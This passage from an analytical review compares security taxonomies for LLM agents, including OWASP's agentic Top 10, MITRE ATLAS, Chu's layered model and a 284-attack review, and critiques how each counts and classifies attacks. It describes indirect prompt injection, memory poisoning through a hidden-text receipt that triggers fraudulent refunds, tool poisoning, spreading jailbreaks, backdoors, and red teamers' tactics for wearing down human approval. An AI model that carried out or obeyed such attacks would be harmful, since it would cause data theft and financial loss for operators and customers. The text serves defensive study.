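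Microsoft's red teamers succeeded most consistently by getting around human approval. They sent so many requests that people stopped reading them, exploited systems that only sometimes asked for approval, and split harmful actions into steps that each looked minor. They most reliably gained initial access through indirect prompt injection, which they often combined with memory poisoning. In several engagements, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent.

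All three of these failures were in the "existing" group in 2025. None of the four novel failures that Microsoft names in its account of the first version appears by name among the main findings. A team that prioritized the novel failures would probably have started with the wrong ones, although the systems tested may have offered fewer opportunities for attacks on groups of agents.

Microsoft doesn't give numbers for these findings. It says approval bypass occurred at "very high frequency" but doesn't report how many engagements, attempts or successes there were. It also says testing disproved some of the 2025 predictions but doesn't say which. The findings can help teams decide what to test, but they can't be compared with AgentFence's break rates or used to estimate how often attacks succeed elsewhere.

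Microsoft's advice on approval is more specific. It recommends building each approval request from the tool call itself instead of from the agent's description of it. A manager at the kitchen company would then see the amount and the destination account, even if the assistant had summarised the payment as a routine kettle refund. This software change reduces a failure of human trust, so ASI09 has at least one operational remedy even though it is not operational itself.

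### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE ATLAS classifies what attackers do. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), it grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, the US non-profit MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Both are organised into tactics (an attacker's aims at a given stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them).

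An investigator can therefore record an attack as a sequence of techniques without choosing one as its true class. For example, the dishonest supplier plants a page, gets the assistant to retrieve it and uses the assistant's payment tool. However, the sequence doesn't identify which weakness the company should fix, because several different combinations of faults could have allowed the same steps. This is why ATLAS and the OWASP lists complement each other, and the latest edition of OWASP's LLM list links to ATLAS (OWASP, 2026).

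### Which threats the frameworks cover

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the agentic Top 10, scored highest, at 65.3%, in the March 2026 comparison that also scored ATFAA. To list the threats, Nguyen and colleagues first wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems. They then prompted a generative model to look for threats to each component and explain why each differed from those already documented for single models. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review of the model's candidates. The final list sorts the threats into nine categories.

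The OWASP initiative also had the best coverage of threats that arise during design. A generative AI toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the best coverage of those that arise during development and operation. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

The study appears to score coverage from 1 to 3, so OWASP's 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum a framework should reach. A framework gets 1 point even if it covers nothing, and without that point OWASP's score would be about 48%. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no framework covers a majority of any category, which otherwise conflicts with a score of 65.3%. But OWASP would then have to average below 2 in all nine categories and still average 1.96 overall, which would require remarkably even coverage.

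The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, averaging 1.231, and data leakage, averaging 1.340. Rescaled to start at zero, these scores would be about 12% and 17%. Non-determinism means that an agent may plan differently when it receives the same input twice, so it may fail a test it has already passed. This makes an agent harder to verify, but it isn't an attack, so a list of attacks could reasonably omit it.

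The low score for data leakage is more surprising, since stolen data appears throughout OWASP's examples. The older LLM list has a separate entry for the disclosure of sensitive information, but the agentic Top 10 does not. Leaks appear there as the result of a hijacked goal or a misused tool, so a team that wants to protect customer records has to look through several entries for relevant advice.

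The scores also depend on how specific the threats are. One threat is a harmful request that arrives on a Friday and goes ahead automatically when nobody responds within two hours. A framework might recommend human approval without covering what happens when the approver is away. The scorer has to decide whether the general advice counts, and a stricter scorer would give every framework a lower score.

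### Useful for checking, unreliable for counting

Entries in a practical list can overlap without much harm. Testing the supplier's page under both ASI01 and ASI06 would take the kitchen company's team an extra hour, but not testing it at all could lose the company a lot of money. Routes are useful entries because they often match someone's job. For example, the person who approves outside software can take ASI04 and examine the parcel-tracking connector.

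The lists should also include outcomes, since investigators usually see the damage before they know its cause. SC Media notes that OWASP lists observable symptoms of a cascade, such as rapid spread from one customer's systems to another's. An operations team can watch for these and isolate the affected agents without first working out whether the original fault was a hallucination or an injection. Microsoft suggests asking whether each failure mode could occur in a given system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Teams can answer these questions even if the categories overlap.

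Counting does, or at least it requires a rule for choosing between classes. OWASP's own examples show how often the choice arises.

| Example | OWASP's entry | Other entries that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email makes Microsoft's Copilot send out earlier messages | ASI01 | ASI02, because Copilot misuses a permitted function |
| Output from a GitHub tool leads an agent to take harmful actions with its own credentials | ASI04 | ASI01 and ASI02 |
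| A web page gets AutoGPT to run an attacker's script | ASI05 | ASI01, because the page redirects the agent |
| An employee approves a fraudulent payment that an agent has described as verified | ASI09 | ASI06, because a poisoned memory entry misled the agent |

Persistent attacks add to the overlap between entries. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco's researchers found in the coding assistant Claude Code that turned a routine developer workflow into a persistent prompt injection. Someone might classify it as ASI01 based on how it worked, or as ASI06 based on how long it lasted. A single incident can also involve several entries in sequence. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the example of a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures.

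Suppose a company records 100 incidents in a year, 60 of which involved hidden text that led an agent to misuse a permitted tool. Under OWASP's definitions, an analyst could file those 60 as goal hijacking, based on how they began, or as tool misuse, based on what the agent did. If an analyst who uses the second method takes over in January from one who used the first, goal hijacking will seem to have almost disappeared, and the company may cut spending on a problem that hasn't changed. Recording every OWASP entry that fits avoids this, but produces at least 160 labels for 100 incidents.

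ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition of its LLM list, drawing on public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. OWASP then built classifiers and used them to find the 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the wider OWASP project, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence decisions about the list.

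Prompt injection still ranked first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may be overestimating it, or they may be right about a danger that hasn't yet caused much recorded harm. The records could also be misleading. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* found that public advisories tend to describe prompt injection as a conventional code weakness. If OWASP's classifiers worked from similar descriptions, they would have filed many prompt injection cases under other entries, making it look rare even if it was often the cause.

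## Classifying by layer, time scale and boundary at once

A scheme can avoid the overlaps in OWASP's list by recording separately how an attack enters, which part of the agent it corrupts and what damage it does. Two taxonomies from 2026 take this approach. One places research on a grid of system layers and time scales. The other describes each threat by four attributes, with as many labels under each as apply.

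### Seven layers and four time scales

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model, which divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. Two weaknesses belong to different layers if a defender watching one would miss an attack on the other and the controls that work for one don't apply to the other. The model is meant to help designers decide where to put a control.

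Chu argues that an attack's name often fails to do this, and cites five documented attacks as evidence. Three of them would count as prompt injection under OWASP's list for LLM applications: documents planted in a search collection, a jailbreak that spreads between agents, and an optimised string of characters that defeats safety training. In Chu's model these belong to the memory, coordination and foundation layers respectively, and each needs a different defence. The five cases show that a shared name can mislead a defender, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how often this happens.

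The model's other axis is the time between planting an attack and the harm it does. A T1 attack does its harm within a single call to the LLM, and a T2 attack takes effect later in the same session. In a T3 attack, something enters the agent's persistent memory in one session and causes harm in another. T4 covers attacks that aren't bounded by sessions. These include behaviour that drifts without anyone planting anything (T4a), and backdoors that lie dormant in an LLM's weights until triggered (T4b).

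Chu sorted 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 into the resulting 28 cells. A paper can go into several cells, so there are 144 placements.

| Layer | What the system takes on trust | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The model's weights and safety training | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2. Cognitive | The agent's own chain of reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | Whatever the agent retrieves | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
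| 4. Tool execution | Tool outputs, as facts about the world | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Coordination | Messages from other agents, according to their role | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Governance | Logs, as a faithful record of what the agent intended | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Chu uses a set of test questions to choose a paper's layer. A paper belongs in the memory layer if the attack writes something that takes effect when the agent reads it later. It belongs in the tool layer if hostile content arrives in a tool's output or affects a tool call, and in the coordination layer (layer 5) if the attack needs more than one agent. Agent Smith, for example, goes in layer 5 because its attack uses a single doctored image that spreads from one agent to its peers and jailbreaks them. The image spreads both within and across the turns of a session,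 so the paper gets both T1 and T2.

Under ATFAA, an attack that is both slow and cognitive must go in one domain or the other, but Chu's grid can record both. In the survey's running example, a customer attaches a receipt to a support ticket about a missing refund. The file contains an instruction in tiny text to remember that one customer's large refunds need no checks. The support agent saves this and handles the ticket normally. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Chu says that neither session contains evidence of the attack. That is true if the logs list only tickets and refunds, but a log of the agent's memory writes would show the suspicious exemption on the first day.

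The cognitive layer (layer 2) covers only reasoning and planning. False memories go in layer 3 and false tool outputs in layer 4, although both work by making the agent believe something untrue. The share of cognitive attacks therefore depends on what the analyst counts as cognitive, as it does with ATFAA's domains. Layer 2 alone has 15% of the placements, layers 2 and 3 together have 33%, and layers 2 to 4 have 51%.

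### How empty the slow, upper corner is

Chu's main finding is that the six cells for slow attacks (T3 and T4) on layers 5 to 7 contain 9 placements, or 6.3% of the total. Chu concludes that researchers have done the least work where the threats are most severe.

Layers 5 to 7 have 38 of the 144 placements, and the slow classes have 39. If time scale were unrelated to layer, about 10.3 placements (38 × 39 / 144) would fall in the corner where the two groups overlap. The actual count is close to that, so the corner isn't a separate gap. Its count is low because researchers have paid less attention to both the upper layers and slow attacks.

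The claim about severity has less support, because Chu didn't rate severity when coding the papers. The survey names covert collusion between agents, corrupted long-term memory and misaligned agents as especially severe threats in this corner. But its table of recommended defences lists collusion as a fast attack and memory poisoning as a layer 3 attack, which leaves only misaligned agents in the corner. The 9 placements are generous too, because two of them are papers about model training that Chu also counts under the cognitive layer.

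Chu points out that the T4 column also combines threats that need different defences. Monitoring an agent over many sessions can reveal drift but not a dormant backdoor, which gives no sign until its trigger appears.

Chu coded all the papers alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would fill in the grid the same way. The rules also assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster class, which tends to reduce the number of papers in the corner of the grid that the main finding is about. The effect is probably small, since recoding the eight least certain papers changed that corner by at most two placements, and its share stayed below 9% under random changes to the coding. However, Chu acknowledges that random changes can't reveal a consistent bias.

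The rules seem to have been hard to apply, even for one person. Under them, T3 is only for attacks that write to an agent's memory. Yet Chu gives T3, among other labels, to a paper on sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger), while noting that this attack writes nothing to memory. The totals don't quite match either. Chu reports 26 papers in two cells and 2 in three, which would make 146 placements instead of 144, and the sleeper agents paper occupies four cells. Chu has released the coding for every paper, so a second coder could check it.

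Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence in the survey. Chu counts three of the seven as containing documented attacks, but the number must be at least four, because the sleeper agents fall in another undefended cell (layer 1, T4). Chu also found that none of ten security benchmarks tests attacks that outlast a session. AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark not among the ten, comes closer. According to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, it plants malicious memories in one phase and tests in a later scenario whether the agent retrieves and acts on them.

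### One cause for every tool-layer attack

An agent should rank the developer's instructions first, then the operator's, then the user's, and last any from the environment, which includes web pages, files and tool outputs. Chu calls the failure to enforce this ranking "principal trust inversion". The agent adds a tool's output to its context without marking it as less trustworthy, and text from the lowest-ranked source then steers its plan. Chu attributes every documented attack at the tool layer to this failure.

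It also explains why indirect prompt injection is a tool-layer attack in this model and not a cognitive one. The injected text corrupts the agent's reasoning, but it arrives in a tool's output, which is where Chu thinks a control belongs. The survey isn't consistent about this. Its example of a cognitive-layer attack is an agent that sets out to summarise an email thread and then forwards it to every contact because one email contains a false instruction. By Chu's own test questions, that attack belongs in layer 4.

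How reviewers classify prompt injection can affect what they conclude the field neglects. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, sorted 85 papers into four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. They class prompt injection and jailbreaks as perception attacks. Perception accounts for 66% of their papers and action for only 4.7%, a split they consider out of line with the real risks. In Chu's grid, tool execution has 19% of the placements, more than any layer except the foundation model, and Chu describes it as heavily studied. The reviews cover different papers and years, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they classify prompt injection.

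Hossain and colleagues had a second coder classify 15 of the papers. Agreement with the first coder was strong (kappa of 0.88), though the sample was small. This suggests that people can apply a filing rule consistently even when it makes tool attacks look rarer than they are.

In a later summary, Chu attributes "nearly all" tool-layer attacks, rather than all of them, to principal trust inversion. The weaker claim is safer, because some of these attacks don't depend on trusting a tool's output. In capability creep, an agent makes a series of calls that are each allowed but together exceed what anyone intended, as when a customer splits one large claim into several small ones. The misleading requests come from the customer, so marking tool outputs as untrusted wouldn't help.

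Autonomous exploitation, in which a person uses an agent to break into someone else's systems, fits even less well. In a 2024 study that Chu cites, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of known software flaws. The agent was following its user's instructions, so its ranking of sources worked as intended.

The single cause is also partly a product of the definitions. Chu defines the tool layer's trust boundary as the agent's acceptance of tool outputs as fact, so attacks on that boundary will involve too much trust in tool outputs. Agents make the same mistake at the memory layer with stored notes, and at the coordination layer with messages from other agents. Chu even says trust inversion is why agents save hostile instructions to memory, as in the receipt example. The term describes many trust-boundary violations well, but it doesn't distinguish the tool layer from the memory and coordination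 layers.

Chu concludes that a tool-layer defence treats only symptoms unless it labels tool outputs by how much the agent should trust them. This undervalues defences such as the payment tool's 30-day check, which protects the company's money even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. A trust label helps only if the model or the surrounding software acts on it.

### A theorem about defences in the wrong layer

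The survey also offers a proof that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another. It assumes that each layer has its own separate kind of data. Let Xᵢ be the data at layer i. A "pure" defence at layer i decides whether to raise an alert from Xᵢ alone, so its alert is a function d(Xᵢ). An attack is "localised" at layer j if it leaves the probability distribution of the data at every other layer unchanged. For any two different layers i and j, the theorem states:

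P(d raises an alert during the attack) = P(d raises an alert without the attack)

The attack doesn't change the distribution of Xᵢ, and d depends only on Xᵢ, so the attack can't change how often d raises an alert.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows directly from the definition of a localised attack. If an attack changes nothing at layer i, a defence that looks only at layer i can't detect it. Defenders need to know how many real attacks are localised, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

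Chu's examples suggest that few attacks are confined to one layer. Text hidden in a web page enters at the tool layer but works by changing the agent's plan, and a check on plans might detect the change. The receipt attack involves an attached file, the agent's memory and the payment tool. Chu also observes that dangerous attacks often span several layers.

The main text gives a looser version of the theorem, in which the attacker only has to introduce the payload at one layer. The proof assumes that the payload causes no visible change anywhere else, but this doesn't follow, since text introduced at layer 4 can change a plan at layer 2. Only the version in the appendix, which uses the stricter definition, holds.

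The layers also probably do not have separate kinds of data. Chu describes the foundation layer's data as trained weights in one passage and as tokens in another. Retrieved documents, saved memories and messages from other agents all reach the model as tokens, so a filter that reads tokens could detect attacks from layers 3, 4 and 5.

Chu recommends defences at several layers, which is sensible with or without the theorem. Some of the details conflict, though. The recommended defences against dormant backdoors include long-term monitoring at the governance layer, but elsewhere Chu says that governance controls cannot detect these backdoors.

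The theorem does illustrate a real problem. In the Postmark incident of 2025, a malicious email connector secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages. The agent planned the same email it would have planned without the attack, so checking its plan could not have revealed the attack. This argument requires only that the attack left the plan unchanged, whatever it did at other layers. A team could therefore use test logs to determine which layers' data each attack changes.

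### A record with four parts

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* reviews 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and describes each threat with a record of four fields:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the affected surface, such as reasoning and planning, memory and knowledge, or action and tools. B is the boundary through which hostile content or authority enters or spreads. P is the security property that fails, and A is the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested the threat. Each field can hold several labels. The boundaries include one between agents, which is not among the seven boundaries that Chen and colleagues list.

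The first three fields describe the threat, but the last describes the evidence. Tool poisoning, for instance, has only the single-agent label because the reviewed experiments used single agents. Systems of several agents may also be vulnerable to it.

The review classifies indirect prompt injection at three levels of detail, with a brief example, an entry for the wider family of attacks that hijack an agent's instructions, and an entry for one experiment from AgentDojo. This benchmark hides instructions in the data that tools return for tasks such as email and banking.

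| Description | Surface | Boundary | Property that fails | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief example | Reasoning and planning | Agent and tool | Authorisation | Not given |
| Threat family | Reasoning and planning | Human and agent; agent and environment; agent and tool | Goal integrity; trust | Single agents; unclassified groups of agents |
| AgentDojo experiment | Reasoning and planning; action and tools | Agent and tool | Goal integrity; authorisation | Single agents |

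The labels don't fully agree. AgentDojo is among the studies listed for the family, but the family entry omits the action surface and the failure of authorisation, and includes a failure of trust that the other two descriptions leave out. According to the review, family entries are summaries whose labels need not all occur together, but a summary should still include every label that its members have. Analysts using this scheme don't have to choose a single class, but they still have to decide which labels apply, and the review doesn't measure how well two analysts would agree.

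The record makes the division between cognitive and operational attacks easier to handle. The AgentDojo attack affects both reasoning and action, and the record can list both without ranking one as primary. Separate fields can also distinguish attacks that share a boundary. Two other experiments in the review both involve communication between agents, but the attacker changes the agents' answers in one and extracts private data in the other.

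The review looks more closely at 22 studies that released code, attack prompts or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks it examines also use single agents. Most of the work concerns prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, with less attention to human oversight, governance and attacks that last across sessions. This broadly agrees with Chu's grid, but the two reviews share many of their sources, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Requiring public materials may also have excluded some research on slower or more complicated attacks, and the review limits its conclusions to the studies it selected.

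The review also recommends reporting whether an attack changed only the model's response, changed the agent's goal, plan or chosen action, or caused a verified harmful change outside the agent. For an experiment, reporting how far the attack got is probably more useful than labelling it cognitive or operational. Two attacks with the same success rate can have very different consequences if one produced a compliant sentence and the other a payment.

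### External entry and internal damage

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents*, use a more conventional set of classes: external interaction attacks, internal cognitive attacks and multi-agent collaboration attacks. In the August 2026 version, they classify an attack by its "initial or dominant compromise point" and say that the classes are not mutually exclusive.

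The initial point and the dominant point of an attack are often different. For example, an attacker might publish a false report about a security threat, and a company's security agent might save the claim to its memory. The attack starts outside the agent but does its lasting damage inside, so Sun and colleagues classify it as internal.

Two of the survey's other examples are harder to tell apart. In one, an agent reads hostile text in web traffic and wrongly reports suspicious activity as a harmless stress test. In the other, an agent reads contradictory text in a log, fails to resolve the contradiction and recommends blocking connections unnecessarily. Both agents reach a bad conclusion because of hostile text in the data they were analysing, but the survey classifies the first attack as external and the second as internal.

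The results also differ from Chu's in ways that the names of the classes wouldn't predict.

| Attack | Chu's layer | Sun and colleagues' class |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Tool execution | External interaction |
| A malicious tool description | Ecosystem | External interaction |
| Poisoned records in memory | Memory | Internal cognitive |
| A malicious tool that intercepts other tools' data | Tool execution | Internal cognitive |
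| Agent Smith's spreading image | Coordination | Internal cognitive |

Sun and colleagues put Agent Smith with the memory attacks because the image spreads through what agents store, although they have a separate class for attacks between agents. "Cognitive" is an odd label for the tool that intercepts data, since the tool can steal data without misleading the agent.

"External" describes where an attack comes from, and "internal cognitive" describes what it damages, so the same attack can easily be both. The four-part record puts these facts in separate fields, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* explicitly rejects treating internal and external as mutually exclusive categories. External attacks also differ from operational ones. The external class includes web pages that work by misleading the model, and none of the three classes is specifically for faults in execution.

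### Two attacks with the same record

The four-part record doesn't encode the order of events or which event caused another, so quite different attacks can look the same. In the receipt attack, a customer's file puts a false exemption into the agent's memory, which later leads to an improper refund. Another customer might persuade the agent to issue an improper refund immediately, and the agent might then save the decision to memory as a precedent. Both attacks cross the boundary between human and agent, affect reasoning, memory and action, and compromise the agent's stored knowledge and authorisation, so their records could be identical.

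They need different defences, however. In the receipt attack, the company has six weeks to find and delete the false note before it loses any money. In the other attack, the money is gone before the note exists, so checking the agent's memory can only prevent a repeat.

Chu's time classes would separate these two cases, since the receipt attack is T3 and the immediate refund is T1. But the classes record only how long the harm took to appear, not the path the attack took through the system. The survey includes diagrams of a few paths, such as one from the tool layer to memory and then to governance, but the 144 placements don't record them.

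Without the order, an investigator can't identify the earliest point at which a control would have stopped the attack. Researchers also can't use such records to find out how often a reasoning fault leads to an execution fault rather than merely occurring in the same incident. One solution is to keep a separate, numbered record for each step, much as MITRE ATLAS lets investigators list an attacker's techniques in sequence. The receipt attack would need a record for saving the note, one for retrieving it and one for paying the refund. To connect the last two, the company would have to log which memories the agent retrieved before it made the payment.

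## One primary cause per attack: a review of 284 attacks

One way to tell the receipt attack from the immediate refund is to record where an attack enters separately from what sets it off. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) does this for 284 attacks. It also gives each attack exactly one class, based on its "decisive causal mechanism", and uses separate fields for its carrier, the capability it abuses and its impact. An analyst can then count each attack once and still look up how it worked.

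The team screened 186 sources and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports available by July 2026. A source had to describe a concrete attack, a security effect or a safeguard in enough technical detail, and the team left out ordinary model errors such as hallucinations. (The review shares its title with a February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, which, according to AEGIS's *ATX-1*, documented 11 failure modes in live agents.)

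### What counts as one attack

A single paper may describe a dozen variations on an attack, so the team needed a rule for counting them. They count two variations as separate attacks if they differ materially in causal mechanism or attack surface, or if a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the insertion point, the activation condition or an essential target results in a different process. New wording, a different victim model or a different goal alone isn't enough.

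For example, instructions hidden in a web page and in an email may count as one attack, because both exploit the way the model confuses instructions with data. Two attacks that arrive in the same add-on count separately if one relies on the model following text and the other on the computer running code. The rule leaves a lot to judgement, since a different delivery route only sometimes justifies counting attacks separately.

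Inconsistent names make counting attacks harder. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found one well-known method for breaking safety training under 29 names. They reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks, partly by manually sorting equivalent names into more than 50 groups.

Incident databases use a different unit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged 602 candidate reports into 487 records, most of them for a single event, campaign or vulnerability. A technique behind ten unrelated incidents could appear as ten records in the registry but one attack in the review.

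### Eight classes and the rules between them

| Class | What decides it | Attacks | Papers (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats untrusted data as instructions | 57 | 38 |
| C2. Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | The attacker manipulates a tool or its interface | 70 | 21 |
| C3. Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack needs poisoned memory or retrieved content | 34 | 21 |
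| C4. Multi-agent attacks | The compromise depends on agents interacting | 18 | 12 |
| C5. Backdoors | A planted backdoor responds to a trigger | 19 | 14 |
| C6. Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The attack exploits the agent's control of a computer or its code | 24 | 10 |
| C7. Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | The attack needs a reusable skill, package or other component | 51 | 17 |
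| C8. Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attacker changes the goal, task state or planning logic | 11 | 4 |

These counts describe the literature and, as Truong-Le and colleagues stress, don't measure how often attackers use each method or how much damage it does. C2 has the most attacks, but C1 appears in more papers than any other cause. Papers with C2 attacks contribute 3.3 of them on average, compared with 1.5 for C1, so a few papers that list many variants could explain why C2 has the most attacks.

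Real incident records don't measure prevalence either. A generative AI agent took the action in 336 of the registry's records. One research website was the first source for 75 of these, and none of those 75 involved actual harm.

The rules classify an attack by its cause, not by where the damage appears. If a hidden trigger makes a model misuse a tool, the attack is C5, because nobody manipulated the tool. Poisoned memory makes an attack C3 only if the attack needs it, and C4 requires more than the presence of several agents. By the same reasoning, a poisoned tool description is C2, and AgentPoison, which plants content in a retrieval collection, is C3. If an incident contains two separate causal processes, the team splits it before classifying each part.

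An attack may need several things at once. The receipt attack fails if the model ignores the tiny text or if the agent has no memory, so asking what the attack needs doesn't identify a single cause. The rules favour C3 here, but they don't settle every case. Agent Smith's doctored image spreads between agents through what they store, so it seems to meet the tests for both C3 and C4, and the published rules don't rank the two. A fixed order of categories, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' runtime scheme, would avoid such ties.

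This problem is older than language models. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) showed that two security flaws could each be classified in several ways under all three schemes it examined.

Some researchers therefore allow several labels per attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, applies every label that fits, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. Kumar and colleagues assign 964 OWASP codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, though they also mark one code per record as primary.

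*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes each indirect prompt injection by nine binary properties rather than assigning it to a class. These include whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the instruction and whether the injection is meant to change the agent's stored state.

Their experiment shows that attacks in a single class can differ in how often they succeed. They took 40 prompt injection tests from AgentDojo and rewrote each instruction so that it applied only under a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed the content of an action but not the choice of action. An agent using GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence resisted all 40 originals, but seven of the new versions (17.5%) succeeded. With CaMeL the rate fell to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its users' tasks. Both sets would presumably be C1 in Truong-Le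 and colleagues' scheme. The experiment was small, and the experimenters chose this model partly because it had resisted every original, so its rate could only stay the same or rise.

### From insertion to activation

Truong-Le and colleagues divide the life of an attack into six stages.

| Stage | What happens | In the receipt attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insertion | The attacker plants malicious content | A customer attaches a receipt with hidden text |
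| 2. Exposure and selection | The agent encounters the content | The support agent opens the file |
| 3. Interpretation and planning | The agent treats it as an instruction, evidence or authority | It accepts the text as a rule to remember |
| 4. Activation and action | The content triggers a harmful action | Six weeks later, it recalls the rule and approves the refund |
| 5. Persistence and propagation | The influence lasts or spreads | The rule remains in memory |
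| 6. Detection, containment and recovery | Defenders find the attack and limit or repair the damage | The company deletes the rule and tries to recover the money |

The stages don't always occur in this order. In the receipt attack, persistence comes before activation, because the rule has to survive for six weeks before it can cause a refund. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) puts persistence fourth of seven steps and the attacker's final action last, which fits this case better. It also notes that attackers can skip or combine steps, and presents the sequence as an aid to thinking rather than a strict taxonomy.

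The immediate refund attack activates as soon as the agent processes the customer's message, but the receipt attack activates only when the agent recalls the rule. If the company examines only the session in which it paid the refund, it will find the rule in the agent's own memory but not the file that put it there.

Chang and colleagues analyse a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows why the distinction matters for trust boundaries. An attacker hid an instruction in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary had helped. Any positive or negative reply made Copilot save a malicious instruction to memory, and that instruction affected later conversations. The document legitimately crossed the boundary between content and agent when Copilot read it. The saved instruction gains unwarranted authority at the boundary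 between memory and future sessions, where the system may treat it as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted document. A defence that only limits what untrusted documents can do may therefore miss it.

Delayed activation is common in the review. Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, 31 activate on retrieval or recall. In 33 attacks, the attacker alters a tool's description and the attack takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. By contrast, 28 attacks begin in outside content and activate as soon as the agent processes it. But some patterns follow from the definitions. For example, all 19 backdoor attacks activate on a trigger because C5 requires one.

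The review doesn't record every boundary an attack crosses. Its list of key boundaries includes one between agents but none between planning and execution. The meaning of "insertion" can also be unclear. In the receipt attack, it could mean attaching the file or writing the rule to memory. The codebook's example of a poisoned memory inserted "through the memory-write path" suggests the second reading, which would make the file the delivery channel.

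### Two coders and 367 attacks

Two people read the sources independently, and a resolver then settled their differences. The first coder recorded 280 attacks and the second 251. The two lists contained 367 distinct identifiers, but only 164 (45%) appeared in both. Both coders chose a class for 159 of the shared attacks, and they agreed on 78.62% of those (kappa = 0.75).

The kappa suggests that two people looking at the same attack will usually classify it the same way, but the 45% overlap suggests that they often won't identify the same attacks. Only about 125 of the 367 identifiers (34%) belonged to attacks that both coders found and put in the same class.

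That 34% probably understates how much the coders agreed. If one coder recorded three variants as a single attack and the other recorded all three, they saw the same evidence but produced different lists. But the kappa may be too high, because attacks that both coders identified separately are probably clearer than the rest.

Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that the reliability of coding is uncertain if nobody has tested whether coders pick out the same units. In his worked example with two observers, agreement is 0.34 when it covers both where the units are and how to label them, and 0.46 when it covers only the labels on passages that both observers marked. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) similarly cautions that agreement on its labels doesn't show that its extraction was complete.

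Studies that fix the units in advance report similar or higher agreement on labels.

| Study | What two people classified | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 159 attacks that both had found | 0.75 |
| Iyer and colleagues | 115 attacks, using a taxonomy of 507 types | 0.70 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 15 papers | 0.88 |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.93 for failure modes across 139 incidents. Truong-Le and colleagues' 0.75 is therefore fairly ordinary, and they deserve credit for also publishing the overlap between their lists. A security team sorting its own incidents can rely more on the 0.75, because each incident already has a ticket. The 45% overlap matters more to anyone comparing totals from two reviews. Totals for small classes are especially sensitive to how incidents are split, and a handful of extra splits could double C8.

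The review details one disagreement, about an attack in a paper on backdoors. The attack takes effect when an agent uses a tool. The first coder chose C2 because the malicious behaviour appeared during tool use, while the second chose C5 because it depended on a planted trigger. The resolver chose C5 because tool use was where the attack became active, not how the agent was compromised.

The published rules cover this case almost word for word, but the two coders still disagreed. The paper doesn't make clear whether they had the final wording when they coded the attacks. If they did, the rule is harder to apply than it looks. If the team wrote the final wording afterwards, agreement might now be higher, but a new pair of coders would be needed to test that.

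Agreement was much lower on some other fields, such as what a safeguard directly protects, where the coders agreed in 40.91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.37. The paper reports no agreement figures for insertion point, activation condition, abused capability or impact, so the part of the scheme that best locates a boundary crossing has no published reliability test.

### Reasoning and execution among the eight classes

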